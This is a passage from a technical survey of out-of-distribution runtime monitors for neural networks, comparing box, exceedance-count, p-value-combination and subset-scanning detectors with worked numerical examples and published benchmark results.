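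More training data cannot correct these mistakes, because adding vectors never shrinks a min–max box. With a million training vectors instead of 10,000, the box would run from about −4.9 to 4.9 and still contain all three points.

### Corners without training data

A box tends to be emptiest at its corners, where every neuron is close to one of its bounds. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed a way to search for corners that the monitor accepts without any evidence from training. They define a corner as a region in which every neuron lies within a small buffer δ of either its lower or its upper bound. A corner is supported if it contains at least one training vector and unsupported otherwise.

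With two choices per neuron, a box over d neurons has 2ᵈ corners, and k boxes have k · 2ᵈ. A training vector can support only one corner of a box if the buffers at the two ends of each interval don't overlap. The 60,000 training images of MNIST could therefore support at most one in 18 million corners of a 40-neuron box. An 84-neuron box has about 2 × 10²⁵ corners, too many to inspect, so the practical problem is to find the ones furthest from the training data.

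One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. The box runs from 0 to 1 on the first neuron and from 2 to 3 on the second, with a buffer of 0.15 on both. The method turns each value into a string of bits. With three bits, the first neuron's values get the code 000 up to 0.15, 001 from there to 0.5, 011 up to 0.85, and 111 above that. The second neuron uses the same codes, with 2 added to each limit. At every corner of the box, each neuron's bits are therefore all 0 or all 1.

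| Training vector | Code | Bits that differ from 000000 (both low) | Bits that differ from 111111 (both high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2.9) | 000111 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.3, 2.6) | 001011 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.6, 2.3) | 011001 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.8, 2.8) | 011011 | 4 | 2 |
| (0.9, 2.1) | 111000 | 3 | 3 |

The first and last vectors support the corners 000111 and 111000. No vector supports the other two corners, but (0.8, 2.8) nearly supports the one where both neurons are high, because its code differs from that corner's by only two bits. The corner where both are low is at least three bits from every training vector, so it is the one to examine first.

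The number of differing bits is a meaningful distance with these codes because moving a value to the next interval always changes exactly one bit, which is not true of the two-bit codes in Cheng's 2020 monitor. The distance is still rough, because the buffers and the middle intervals have different widths and a step on one neuron counts as much as a step on any other.

For larger layers, the method stores the training codes in a binary decision diagram, as the on/off pattern monitor does. It builds a second diagram of all corners by requiring each neuron's bits to match one another, then subtracts the training codes. This leaves the unsupported corners without listing them one by one. To remove those close to the training data, the method adds every code that differs from a training code in one bit, repeats this up to a chosen distance, and subtracts the enlarged set. In the example, a distance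 of two would leave only the both-low corner.

The diagrams also limit the method to small layers. With two bits per neuron, an 84-neuron layer needs 168 variables, and the on/off monitor had difficulty at around 200. A layer of 512 neurons is probably too large unless the designer monitors only a subset of them.

If the monitor has several boxes, an unsupported corner of one may lie inside another. Cheng, Wu and colleagues discard such a corner when its outermost point is inside the other box by more than the buffer on every neuron. This avoids examining a region that another box already covers, but it can discard corners that should be examined, since the other box may be just as empty there.

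### How the network behaves in the corners

An unsupported corner matters only if the network makes bad predictions there and inputs can reach it. To test the predictions, Cheng, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 unsupported corners of a 40-neuron layer in an MNIST classifier, drew ten random points from each, and fed these points to the rest of the network as activation vectors. The network was highly confident about many of them, even though the corners were more than three bits from any training code. An input that produced such a vector would get past both the box monitor and a softmax threshold.

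Their remedy is to retrain the layers after the box. The training set combines the original activation vectors, with their usual labels, and points from the unsupported corners, with a target probability of 0.1 for each of the ten digits. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the recorded boxes remain valid. After retraining, the corner points had an average softmax value of 0.1. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images.

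The monitor still accepts these corners, but a softmax threshold can now reject them. It is less clear how much this helps elsewhere, because the measured confidences appear to come from the same corners used for retraining, and 1,000 corners are only about one in a billion of those in a 40-neuron box. The method also works only near the corners. It could find the corners beyond A, where every neuron is high, and beyond B, where one is high and the other low. But it would not sample A or B themselves unless the buffers were very wide, and it could not find C, in the middle of the box.

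There is less evidence that inputs can reach the corners. Cheng, Wu and colleagues first tried to compose suitable images by hand. For each neuron, they took the five images with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, and used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace which parts of each image were responsible. They hoped to combine the parts that push each neuron towards the desired bound, but this failed because the same regions often mattered for both high and low activations. On a 20 km/h sign, for example, the areas responsible for a neuron's highest and lowest values overlapped considerably.

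They then started from a training image and changed its pixels step by step to minimise

$$-\lambda \cdot \text{crossentropy}(f(x), y) + \lVert v(x) - p \rVert,$$

where the first term rewards a wrong prediction and the second pulls the activation vector v(x) towards a point p in the chosen corner. In one example, a slightly altered image of a 1 landed in an unsupported corner and the network read it as a 4. With small buffers, however, the search often struggled to reach a given corner. This doesn't prove that no image could reach it, which would take formal verification. At any rate, these were images that an optimiser built for the purpose, so they say little about how often natural inputs land in a corner.

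### What clustering repairs

A more direct remedy is to replace one large box with several small ones. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding boxes to cut away unrealistic corners. Clustering already does this to some extent. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) proposed clustering coverage, a measure of how much empty space clustering removes.

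Their example has five vectors in two clusters. The first cluster consists of (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and the second of (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. They divide each side into as many equal parts as there are vectors, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 cells. The box around the first cluster touches four of these cells, and the box around the second touches three. The clustering coverage is

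$$\frac{4 + 3}{25} = 0.28.$$

The two small boxes fill only 12.5% of the large box's area. The cell count gives a higher figure because it includes every cell that a box touches. But counting cells still works when a neuron has the same value throughout a cluster. In that case the box has no width on that coordinate, so its volume is zero, however wide it is on the others. When boxes overlap, the method estimates the coverage from pairs of boxes instead of calculating it exactly. The upper and lower estimates differed by less than 0.1% in the experiments.

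Low coverage means clustering has removed a lot of space, but it doesn't measure how empty the remaining boxes are. In a 40-neuron layer, two boxes that each span half of every interval would cover about two trillionths of the original box, but each could still have the same proportion of unsupported corners as the original.

Clustering the training vectors would exclude B. K-means would first split their long, narrow cloud across the middle. The box for the upper half would run from about −0.4 to 3.85 on both coordinates, and the box for the lower half from about −3.85 to 0.4. B, at (1, −1), would be outside both. The vector (3, 1) departs from the correlation by the same amount but would be inside the upper box. The first split reduces the sum of squared distances by about 62%, so the stopping rule from the previous section would keep adding clusters, and further splits would exclude (3,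 1) too.

The same rule would never split the data around A and C. Splitting 100 independent coordinates in two removes about 64% of the variance along one direction, which is only 0.64% of the total. That is far below the threshold of τ = 0.07 that Henzinger and colleagues mostly used, so the search would stop at one box. Forcing more splits would not help much. With 20 random groups of 500 vectors, the highest value of each neuron in a group would typically be about 3.0, and A would still be inside nearly every box. Even a box drawn around only 20 vectors would almost certainly contain C. Clustering excludes gaps between groups and follows strong correlations between a few neurons, but it does little to exclude vectors like A and C when the familiar data form a single round cloud.

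### The uncertain verdict

Wu and colleagues also use the training inputs that the original monitor discards. For each class, they draw one set of boxes around the inputs that the network correctly assigned to that class and another around those it assigned there by mistake. The monitor accepts a new vector that lies only in a box of correct inputs. If the vector lies in both kinds of box, the verdict is "uncertain". The monitor rejects all other vectors.

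In a small example, the network correctly assigned four inputs to class 1, with the output vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It also assigned two class 2 inputs to class 1, with the vectors (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct vectors would also contain both mistakes, making the region around the mistakes uncertain. With one box around the first two correct vectors and another around the last two, the mistakes fall in the gap between the boxes and the uncertain region disappears. A new input at (0.58, 0.56), which the single box would have accepted, also falls in the gap and triggers a warning.

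Frequent uncertain verdicts can mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate its correct predictions from its mistakes. If the boxes are too coarse, shrinking them should reduce the uncertainty. But this test can be misleading, because a box drawn around a single vector overlaps with almost nothing and accepts almost no new inputs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the cases where uncertainty fell to zero.

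They built 480 monitors for a network that classifies MNIST digits, one for each combination of 12 values of τ, ten classes and four layers. They tested the monitors with 10,000 digits as familiar inputs and 10,000 clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST as novel ones. At the output layer, false alarms were rare but misses were very common, even though clothes look nothing like digits. These misses are better evidence of a practical problem than the artificial corner images, because the clothing pictures were ordinary images not designed to fool the monitor.

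Lowering τ, which creates more and smaller boxes, reduced the misses considerably. The monitors did not begin to accept fewer familiar digits until τ was very small, mostly below 0.1, so most of the boxes had been larger than necessary. The best τ varied between classes, and choosing it separately for each class gave a better balance of errors than using one value for all. Changing τ made no difference for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9.

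Clustering no longer gives easy gains once the smaller boxes start to exclude familiar inputs along with novel ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that boxes may be the wrong shape for the data or that the network mixes familiar and novel inputs in the same region. A different shape could help in the first case, but in the second, no boundary at that layer would separate the two kinds of input.

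### Boxes also raise false alarms

One might expect a shape with so much empty space to at least accept nearly every familiar input. With many neurons, it doesn't. By the counting argument in the previous section, a new familiar vector falls outside a single min–max box with a probability of at most 2d/(n + 1). For 512 neurons and 5,000 training vectors, which match the last hidden layer of an 18-layer ResNet and one class of CIFAR-10, this is

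$$\frac{2 \times 512}{5001} \approx 20.5\%.$$

The true false-alarm rate depends on how the neurons are related, and real layers fall somewhere between two extremes. If the neurons vary independently, the vector has a (4999/5001)⁵¹² chance of staying inside all 512 intervals, so the false-alarm rate is 18.5%, close to the limit. If they rise and fall together perfectly, the vector falls outside either all the intervals or none of them, and the rate is only 0.04%.

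The problem gets worse with more neurons and fewer training images. A 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer and about 1,300 training images per class. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is then above 100%, which makes it uninformative. If the neurons were independent, the rate would be about 96%. To guarantee an average rate of at most 5%, a box needs about 40 training vectors per neuron, or roughly 20,000 for 512 neurons.

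Learning theory has a stricter version of this calculation. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) consider the tightest rectangle around a set of points in two dimensions. With at least

$$m = \frac{4}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{4}{\eta}$$

training points, its error rate is at most ε with probability 1 − η. Setting both to 5% gives 351 points. The 4 stands for the four sides of the rectangle, so a box with 2d sides needs (2d/ε) ln(2d/η) points, which is about 203,000 for 512 neurons. The number is ten times higher than before because it protects against an unlucky training set, whereas the 20,000 vectors only keep the rate low on average.

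The textbook problem assumes that the region to be learned is itself a rectangle. The tightest rectangle around the examples then lies inside the true one, so it can wrongly reject a point but never wrongly accept one. Familiar activation vectors need not fill a rectangle. When they don't, the formula still limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit misses such as A, B and C.

### Widening or tightening the box

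The usual way to reduce false alarms is to widen the box. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) does this for large language models adapted to a particular subject with LoRA, a technique that trains small additional matrices instead of the whole model. The monitor draws boxes around clusters of activations from the training questions and extends each interval at both ends by a multiple of the neuron's standard deviation within the cluster. The evaluation sets this multiple using the FPR95 criterion, so that the method can be compared fairly with others. A paraphrase of a training question can also trigger a false alarm if its activations are far from the original's, which the method addresses separately, during fine-tuning.

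In the example with 100 independent neurons, extending the intervals by one standard deviation would cut false alarms from about 2% to roughly 0.02%. It would also multiply the box's volume by ten billion and make the box accept a vector with 4.0 on every coordinate, whose squared length is 1,600. Even the 10% widening that Henzinger and colleagues applied to traffic signs multiplies the volume of an 84-neuron box by about 3,000.

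Enlarging a box does harm only when novel inputs fall in the added space, so the increase in volume overstates the harm. Apparently few novel inputs fell there when Henzinger and colleagues stretched their boxes to include the familiar test images. But enlarging a box can never make it reject a novel input it already accepted, because the new box contains everything inside the old one.

Tightening the box is a poor way to remove the misses because it rejects more familiar inputs. Lowering one neuron's upper bound to 1.95 would exclude A but reject about 2.5% more of the familiar inputs, and a vector with 1.9 on that neuron and 2.0 on the others would still be accepted. Limiting all 100 neurons to values between −2.0 and 2.0 would only just bring the bounds to A, and the monitor would already reject 99% of familiar inputs. To exclude B, an interval has to stop short of 1 or −1, which rejects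 about 16% of familiar inputs. Excluding C is worse still, because an interval that leaves out a neuron's average value rejects at least half of them.

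## Adding up small deviations across many neurons

A box monitor warns when any neuron leaves its interval, so the intervals must be wide enough that familiar inputs almost never fall outside any of them. A detector that tolerates some neurons outside their intervals can use much tighter ones. Suppose each of 100 independent neurons has an interval that contains 90% of its values on familiar inputs. A box with these intervals would warn on 99.997% of familiar inputs. A detector that warns only when more than 20 neurons are outside their intervals would warn on fewer than one in a thousand.

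### Exceedance count and exceedance distance

Yahiaoui and colleagues turned the box monitor into a score, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS). As before, each class has several clusters with one min–max box each. For an input x with predicted class k, the exceedance count is the number of coordinates outside their intervals, taken from whichever of the class's boxes gives the smallest number:

$$\text{EC}(x, k) = \min_{c \in C_k} \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(v_i(x) \notin [l_{c,i},\, u_{c,i}]\big).$$

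Here C_k is the set of clusters of class k, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A count of 0 means that the original monitor would have accepted the input. The exceedance distance adds up how far the coordinates are outside:

$$\text{ED}(x, k) = \min_{c \in C_k} \sum_i \max\big(l_{c,i} - v_i(x),\; v_i(x) - u_{c,i},\; 0\big).$$

In the toy network, the input (0.2, 0.3) produces the activation vector (0.20, 0.24). Its two values are below the class 1 intervals by 0.10 and 0.21, so its exceedance count is 2 and its exceedance distance is 0.31. For the vector (0.54, 0.48), the first value is above its interval by 0.02 and the second is inside its interval, so the count is 1 and the distance is 0.02.

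The count treats tiny and huge exceedances alike, while the distance accounts for their size but can be dominated by neurons with a wide range of values. BBAS rescales most of the recorded values layer by layer, which balances the layers but not the neurons within each layer. Choosing between the count and the distance made little difference in the main image tests, where AUROC differed by at most 1.2 points. Both scores add up evidence across neurons, unlike the distance d₊ that Lukina and colleagues used.

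When the network is unsure of the class, a score based only on the predicted class can be misleading. BBAS therefore has a version that averages over all K classes, weighted by the network's output probabilities:

$$\text{Agg}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\text{AS}(x, k),$$

where AS is either of the two scores. The toy input (0.63, 0.535) shows the effect. Its vector fits the class 1 box but has two exceedances in the class 2 box, and the network narrowly predicts class 2, with a probability of 0.501. The count for the predicted class is 2, and the averaged count is 1.0.

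Yahiaoui and colleagues interpret the average as the expected score when the true class is unknown. Averaging also makes the score depend on the network's output confidence. Suppose a vector has no exceedances in a class 1 box but 40 in the best class 2 box. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and class 2 the remaining 0.01, the averaged count is 0.4. If the class 1 probability falls to 0.6 and class 2 gets the rest, the count rises to 16, although the activations fit the predicted class equally well. This dependence on confidence helps when novel inputs make the network less confident, but it also raises the score of familiar inputs that are hard to classify.

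Scoring is fast. On CIFAR-100, scoring the test set took 0.8 seconds on top of the 4 seconds the network needed to process it. Building the monitor took 60 seconds, with 46 spent running the network on the training images, 14 on clustering, and less than 0.1 on computing the bounds.

### How tight the bounds should be

Counting does not help with test point A if the bounds are the minimum and maximum of 10,000 training vectors. Those bounds are near ±3.85, and A has 2.0 on all 100 coordinates, so its exceedance count and exceedance distance are both 0. For counting to help, the bounds have to be inside the range of the data. One way to do this is to set them at quantiles, so that a fixed share of the familiar values falls outside at each end.

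| Bounds | Position | Exceedances expected | Exceedances of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | ±3.85 | About 0.02 | 0 |
| 1% and 99% quantiles | ±2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 5% and 95% quantiles | ±1.645 | 10, give or take 3 | 100 |

The count jumps abruptly from 0 to 100 because all of A's coordinates are equal. Real vectors have coordinates of many sizes, so their counts change more gradually. But with any fixed cut-off, deviations below it add nothing to the count, however many there are. For example, a vector with 1.6 on every coordinate has a squared length of 256, which is 11 standard deviations above average, but its exceedance count is 0 even with the 5% bounds.

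Small clusters can also tighten the bounds. BBAS sets the number of clusters in a class to the square root of the number of training vectors, so 10,000 vectors would give 100 clusters. If these were random groups of 100 vectors each, A would exceed about ten of the upper bounds in a typical box and about three in the box that fits it best. A familiar vector would usually exceed at most one in its best-fitting box, so A would stand out, though only modestly, even with min–max bounds.

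### RangeAD

In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) give each neuron one interval for all familiar data, rather than one per class or cluster. The interval runs from the σ-quantile to the (1 − σ)-quantile of the neuron's activations on that data, and an input's score is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their intervals. The authors recommend σ > 0 when the familiar data may contain a few anomalies, so that a single extreme value can't stretch an interval. The threshold for the score can be a share of the monitored neurons, such as 10%.

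Their main test used 12 collections of tabular data, each with at least 30 features, several normal classes and a set of anomalies. They trained a small classifier on the normal classes, monitored its first two hidden layers with σ = 1%, and compared the count with 18 other anomaly detectors. Classifiers with 100, 500 and 1,000 neurons per hidden layer all gave a better average AUROC than any of the 18. The worst of the three averaged 79%, and the best competitor, an autoencoder, averaged 76%. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and a large reproduction error signals an anomaly. A lead of three points over 12 collections is not large, but the method was also the fastest. It took about 2 milliseconds to score, while the next fastest detector took 3.7 and the autoencoder took roughly 100 times as long as the method. These times leave out the classifier's pass, since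 the classifier would run anyway.

Hinkamp and colleagues also varied the bounds. Bounds at or beyond the minimum and maximum gave an AUROC of at most 76%, while quantile bounds came close to 80%. Bounds that extended the quartiles outwards did about as well as quantile bounds but raised far more false alarms when the threshold was 10% of the neurons. The advantage of quantile bounds makes sense if many anomalies, like A, deviate moderately on many neurons.

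More surprisingly, the detector worked almost as well before the classifier was trained. With random weights, its average AUROC was higher than that of nearly all the competitors. This may be because each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input features, so its range limits a combination of features rather than a single one. If the two numbers in test point B, (1, −1), were input features, about a quarter of all random weighted sums of them would fall outside their 1% bounds, compared with only 2% for a familiar input. Training improved the results further, but on tabular data much of the detector's performance apparently comes from checking many combinations of features.

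The image experiment monitored 17,664 values inside a Swin V2 transformer, a network trained on ImageNet. The familiar test images came from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and the novel ones were photographs of space and optical illusions involving animals. Another test used recordings of city sounds, with gunshots as the novel sounds. The table shows AUROC for σ = 0.1%. An isolation forest scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the other data, and Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a single point.

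| Novel data | RangeAD | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal illusions | 99.5% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| Space photographs | 95.9% | 49.8% | 18.6% | 67.6% |
| Gunshots | 91.4% | 69.4% | 80.0% | 79.3% |

RangeAD scored each image collection in about 0.013 seconds. The isolation forest took 0.8 seconds, and the other two took several minutes. The autoencoder's 18.6% means it usually rated space photographs as more ordinary than the familiar images, perhaps because large dark areas are easy to reproduce.

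These results are limited evidence for counting exceedances, because the three competitors are separate models that don't use the classifier. The comparison therefore also reflects the benefit of having a large trained network. Because of memory limits, the autoencoder and Deep SVDD also trained on only a tenth of the images used to set RangeAD's bounds. A comparison with other detectors that use the same activations would be more informative, but there was none for images.

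### Combining tail probabilities

A detector can calculate how unusual each value is instead of choosing one cut-off. The p-value of a neuron is the probability that a familiar input produces a value at least as extreme as the observed one. If the neuron's values follow a standard normal distribution on familiar inputs, a value of 2.0 has a p-value of 0.0455, counting both high and low values as extreme. To avoid assuming a normal distribution, the detector can estimate the p-value as the share of familiar inputs with more extreme values.

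Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the m p-values:

$$F = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i.$$

For independent neurons and familiar inputs, F has a mean of 2m and a standard deviation of 2√m. With 100 neurons, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 20. For A, F is −200 × ln 0.0455 ≈ 618, about 21 standard deviations above the mean.

The Simes method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the most striking one after allowing for its rank:

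$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_i \frac{m}{i}\, p_{(i)}.$$

The Simes method multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the second smallest by m/2, and so on, then takes the minimum. For independent neurons, the result is itself a p-value. All of A's p-values are equal, so the minimum is at i = 100 and the result is 0.0455, the same as the p-value of a single neuron at 2.0.

A third statistic, higher criticism, counts exceedances at every possible cut-off. For each cut-off, it measures how many standard deviations the count is above its expected value, and it keeps the largest result:

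$$\text{HC} = \max_i \frac{i - m\,p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{m\,p_{(i)}\,(1 - p_{(i)})}}.$$

At a cut-off of 0.0455, one would expect 4.55 of A's 100 p-values to be that small, with a standard deviation of 2.08. All 100 are, so HC is about 46. The reference values for HC have a long tail because a single very small p-value can make HC large. About 1% of familiar vectors have an HC of at least 10 because of their most extreme neuron alone.

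The next table compares the three methods on A and two other vectors, whose remaining neurons have ordinary values.

| Vector | Fisher | Simes | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 100 neurons at 2.0 | 21 standard deviations above the mean | 0.0455 | 46 |
| One neuron of 100 at 5.0 | 1.3 standard deviations above the mean | 0.00006 | 132 |
| 30 neurons of 10,000 at 3.5 | 2.0 standard deviations above the mean | 0.13 | 14 |

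Fisher's method is best when many neurons deviate a little. The random variation of the other 99 terms can hide one large deviation. Simes is better at detecting a single large deviation than many small ones, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would catch the lone neuron at 5.0 but accept A. The last vector has too few deviations for Fisher, and none is large enough for Simes. Higher criticism can detect it because 35 p-values are below a cut-off, when fewer than five would be expected by chance.

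Fixed bounds have the same trade-off. A min–max box would catch the lone neuron at 5.0, but a count of neurons outside their 5% bounds would miss it, because the count would rise by only about one.

*ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses tail probabilities for general anomaly detection, without a neural network. The method estimates the distribution of each feature from the data, finds the tail probability of each value of a new point, and combines these probabilities into one score. Applied to activations instead of input features, it would belong with the methods above. It was one of the 18 competing methods in the RangeAD test on tabular data, so its average AUROC there was no higher than 76%.

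### From channels to a verdict on the whole network

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, combine p-values across an entire image network. Such networks contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one value per position. Their preferred detector, MaSF (for max, Simes and Fisher), works as follows:

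1. It reduces each channel to its largest activation and calculates a p-value by comparing this with the training images of the predicted class. Both unusually high and unusually low values count.
2. It combines the channel p-values in each layer with the Simes formula. The rank of the result among those of the training images gives the layer's p-value.
3. It combines the layer p-values with Fisher's formula and ranks the total among familiar images that the network did not train on. This gives the final p-value.

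The ranking in the second step puts layers on the same scale regardless of how many channels they have. It also avoids relying on the theoretical distribution of the Simes statistic, which may not hold when channels are correlated.

If the detector calculates a final p-value for every class and warns only when the largest is at most α, its false-alarm rate is guaranteed not to exceed α. If it uses only the predicted class, the network's mistakes weaken the guarantee. For a network that is right 95% of the time and α = 5%, the limit is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 9.75%. Both guarantees require held-out images in the last step. Haroush and colleagues used only training images in their main comparison, to match other methods, but report that a valid version with held-out images had similar detection results.

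The table shows the average share of novel images that each combination of Simes and Fisher detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The average is over 18 tests, which covered nine pairs of familiar and novel image collections with two different networks each.

| Combining channels | Combining layers | Novel images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% |
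| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% |

Using the mean of each channel instead of its maximum lowered all four results, to between 80.1% and 91.1%.

Fisher's method works better across layers, which suggests that signs of novelty spread through the network. Simes may work better within a layer because only a few channels respond to a novel input, or because many respond but are so strongly correlated that Fisher's sum becomes unreliable. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. When they kept a random 10% of the channels in every layer, detection fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. It should have fallen much more if only a few channels carried the evidence.

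MaSF had the best average detection rate of the five methods compared, ahead of a detector based on Gram matrices (94.9%), one based on Mahalanobis distance (86.1%) and the softmax baseline (46.7%). MaSF's worst result was 83.7%, compared with 41.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. No method was best on every test, and Haroush and colleagues point out that none could be expected to be, because the best method depends on what the novel inputs look like.

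The number of training images limits how small a p-value can get. With 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, even a value far outside the training range gets a one-sided p-value of about 1/501. In a layer with 512 channels, one such channel gives a Simes value of about 1, which is no evidence of novelty, while twenty would give about 0.05. With small classes, the Simes value therefore depends largely on how many channels leave their training range, much like an exceedance count.

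### Searching for the most unusual group

Subset scanning searches for the group of neurons whose p-values are jointly the most surprising. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, apply it to images with small changes that an attacker has designed to fool a classifier. They calculate the p-value of each neuron j by comparing its activation $A_j$ with those from M familiar images:

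$$p_j = \frac{\#\{\text{familiar images with activation} \ge A_j\} + 1}{M + 1}.$$

Only unusually high activations count here. The score of a group is large when more of its p-values are below some level α than one would expect by chance. They measure this excess with the Berk–Jones statistic,

$$N \left[ r \ln \frac{r}{\alpha} + (1 - r) \ln \frac{1 - r}{1 - \alpha} \right],$$

where N is the size of the group and r is the share of its p-values below α.

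A layer with J neurons has 2ᴶ possible groups, but the search does not have to try them all. For any given α, the best group contains exactly the neurons with p-values up to α. The algorithm therefore sorts the neurons by p-value and tests only the first one, the first two, the first three and so on. In these groups r = 1, so the score simplifies to

$$k \ln \frac{1}{p_{(k)}}$$

for the k smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.80, the four scores are 4.6, 7.8, 10.5 and 0.9. The search returns the first three neurons, which also tells the user where the anomaly is.

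A scores 378, because all 100 neurons have a one-sided p-value of 0.0228. In a familiar vector with 100 independent neurons, the most unusual group typically scores around 40. A single neuron at 5.0 would score only 15 on its own, so it would hardly affect the result. Setting an upper limit on α, as the algorithm allows, lowers the scores of familiar vectors and makes small groups easier to notice.

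Cintas and colleagues scanned the layers of an autoencoder, using 7,000 familiar images to compute the p-values and 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked images to test the scan. In the first layer, AUROC was between 86% and 97% for Fashion-MNIST, depending on the attack, and almost 100% for MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell to around 50% by the second convolutional layer and well below 50% in some deeper layers. They attribute the drop to the autoencoder mapping the altered images back to the patterns it expects. First-layer AUROC for one attack also dropped from 96% to 82% when 9% of the autoencoder's training images came from that attack.

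Attacked images do not come from a new class, so these figures do not predict how well the scan would find unfamiliar objects. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) later applied subset scanning to large language models to check whether their internal states contain unusual patterns, such as those linked to false statements. The method does not require knowing the type of pattern in advance.

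### Correlated neurons

The reference values for Fisher's method, Simes and higher criticism assume that neurons are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 100 neurons form ten groups of ten identical neurons. Fisher's statistic still averages 200 on familiar inputs, but its standard deviation rises from 20 to 63. A threshold of 249, which gives 1% false alarms for independent neurons, now gives 20%. If all 100 neurons are identical, it gives 29%. Exceedance counts have the same problem, because the activations of correlated neurons tend to leave their intervals together.

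Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out familiar inputs fixes this. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for Fisher's statistic would move to 376 with ten groups and to 921 with 100 identical neurons. A scores 618, so it would trigger a warning with ten groups but not with identical neurons. Accepting A is correct when the neurons are identical, because they all give the same information and about one familiar input in 22 would be at least as extreme.

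Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but not the evidence lost to duplication. Haroush and colleagues saw a sign of this in DenseNet, an image network in which each layer passes its output to all later ones. They suspect that the resulting correlation between layers made Fisher's total more variable. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and images of house numbers as the novel data, MaSF detected 83.7% of novel images with DenseNet and 89.7% with a ResNet.

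### Why B and C still pass

Test point B, (1, −1), has a p-value of 0.32 on both neurons, so it falls within the 5% bounds. Its Fisher statistic is 4.6, close to the average of 4 for two neurons. Recalibrating the threshold does not help, because the anomaly is in how the two values relate, and the methods discard that information when they calculate a separate p-value for each neuron.

One fix is to also keep ranges for the products of pairs of neurons. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.95 usually have the same sign, so the lowest product among the 10,000 training vectors would be no less than about −0.4. B's product of −1 would fall outside that range. The Gram matrix detector in the comparison with MaSF multiplies pairs of channels, records the minimum and maximum of each product, and adds up how far a new input's products fall outside those ranges. This takes more computation, because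 512 channels have about 131,000 distinct products. In a small network whose own pass took 12 milliseconds, computing the Gram matrix statistics took 394 milliseconds, while computing the MaSF statistics took 12.

C, with 0 on all 100 coordinates, passes for a different reason. All its p-values are 1, so its Fisher statistic is 0, the lowest possible value. A detector that warns only about high totals will therefore rate C as the most ordinary vector possible. But 0 is ten standard deviations below the mean of 200, so a detector that also warned about unusually low totals would catch it. Counting exceedances of 5% bounds would also catch C if the detector warned about low counts, since only about one familiar vector in 38,000 would have no exceedances.

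MaSF treats both ends as unusual when it ranks the layers, so it could notice C. But because it uses Simes, changing C slightly would make C look much less unusual. If every coordinate were 0.1 instead of 0, the Simes value would be 0.92, which 8% of familiar vectors exceed, while Fisher's statistic would still be only 17. Correlation between neurons also makes low totals more common among familiar inputs, so C would stand out less in a real layer than in this example.

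## Other bounding shapes: balls, octagons, rotated boxes and convex hulls

A box accepts A and B because it limits each neuron separately. Other shapes limit combinations of neurons. A ball limits the distance from a centre, an octagon adds limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, and a rotated box limits weighted sums of all the neurons. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training vector. The table gives each shape's computational requirements and verdicts for d neurons and n training vectors, with one shape per class.

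| Shape | Numbers stored | Work per check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2d | 2d comparisons | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ball | d + 1 | one distance | warns | accepts | accepts |
| Octagon | 2d² | 2d² comparisons | accepts | warns | accepts |
| Box along principal axes | d² + 2d | d² multiplications | warns (almost always) | warns | accepts |
| Randomly rotated box | d² + 2d | d² multiplications | warns (over 99% of rotations) | warns (about a quarter of rotations) | accepts |
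| Convex hull | up to nd | a search over n weights | warns | warns | accepts |

None of these shapes rejects C. They are all convex, so a shape that contains two vectors also contains every point on the straight line between them. A convex shape around the training vectors therefore contains their mean, and C is almost exactly there. Rejecting C requires a shape with a hole, such as the shell between two balls with radii of 7.4 and 12.7, the smallest and largest lengths among the training vectors. This shell would also reject A.

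### Balls

A ball monitor records a centre, usually the mean of the training vectors, and the distance from that centre to the farthest training vector. In the example with 100 neurons, that distance is about 12.7. A has a length of 20, so it is far outside the ball. The monitor flags A because the squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations of all 100 neurons.

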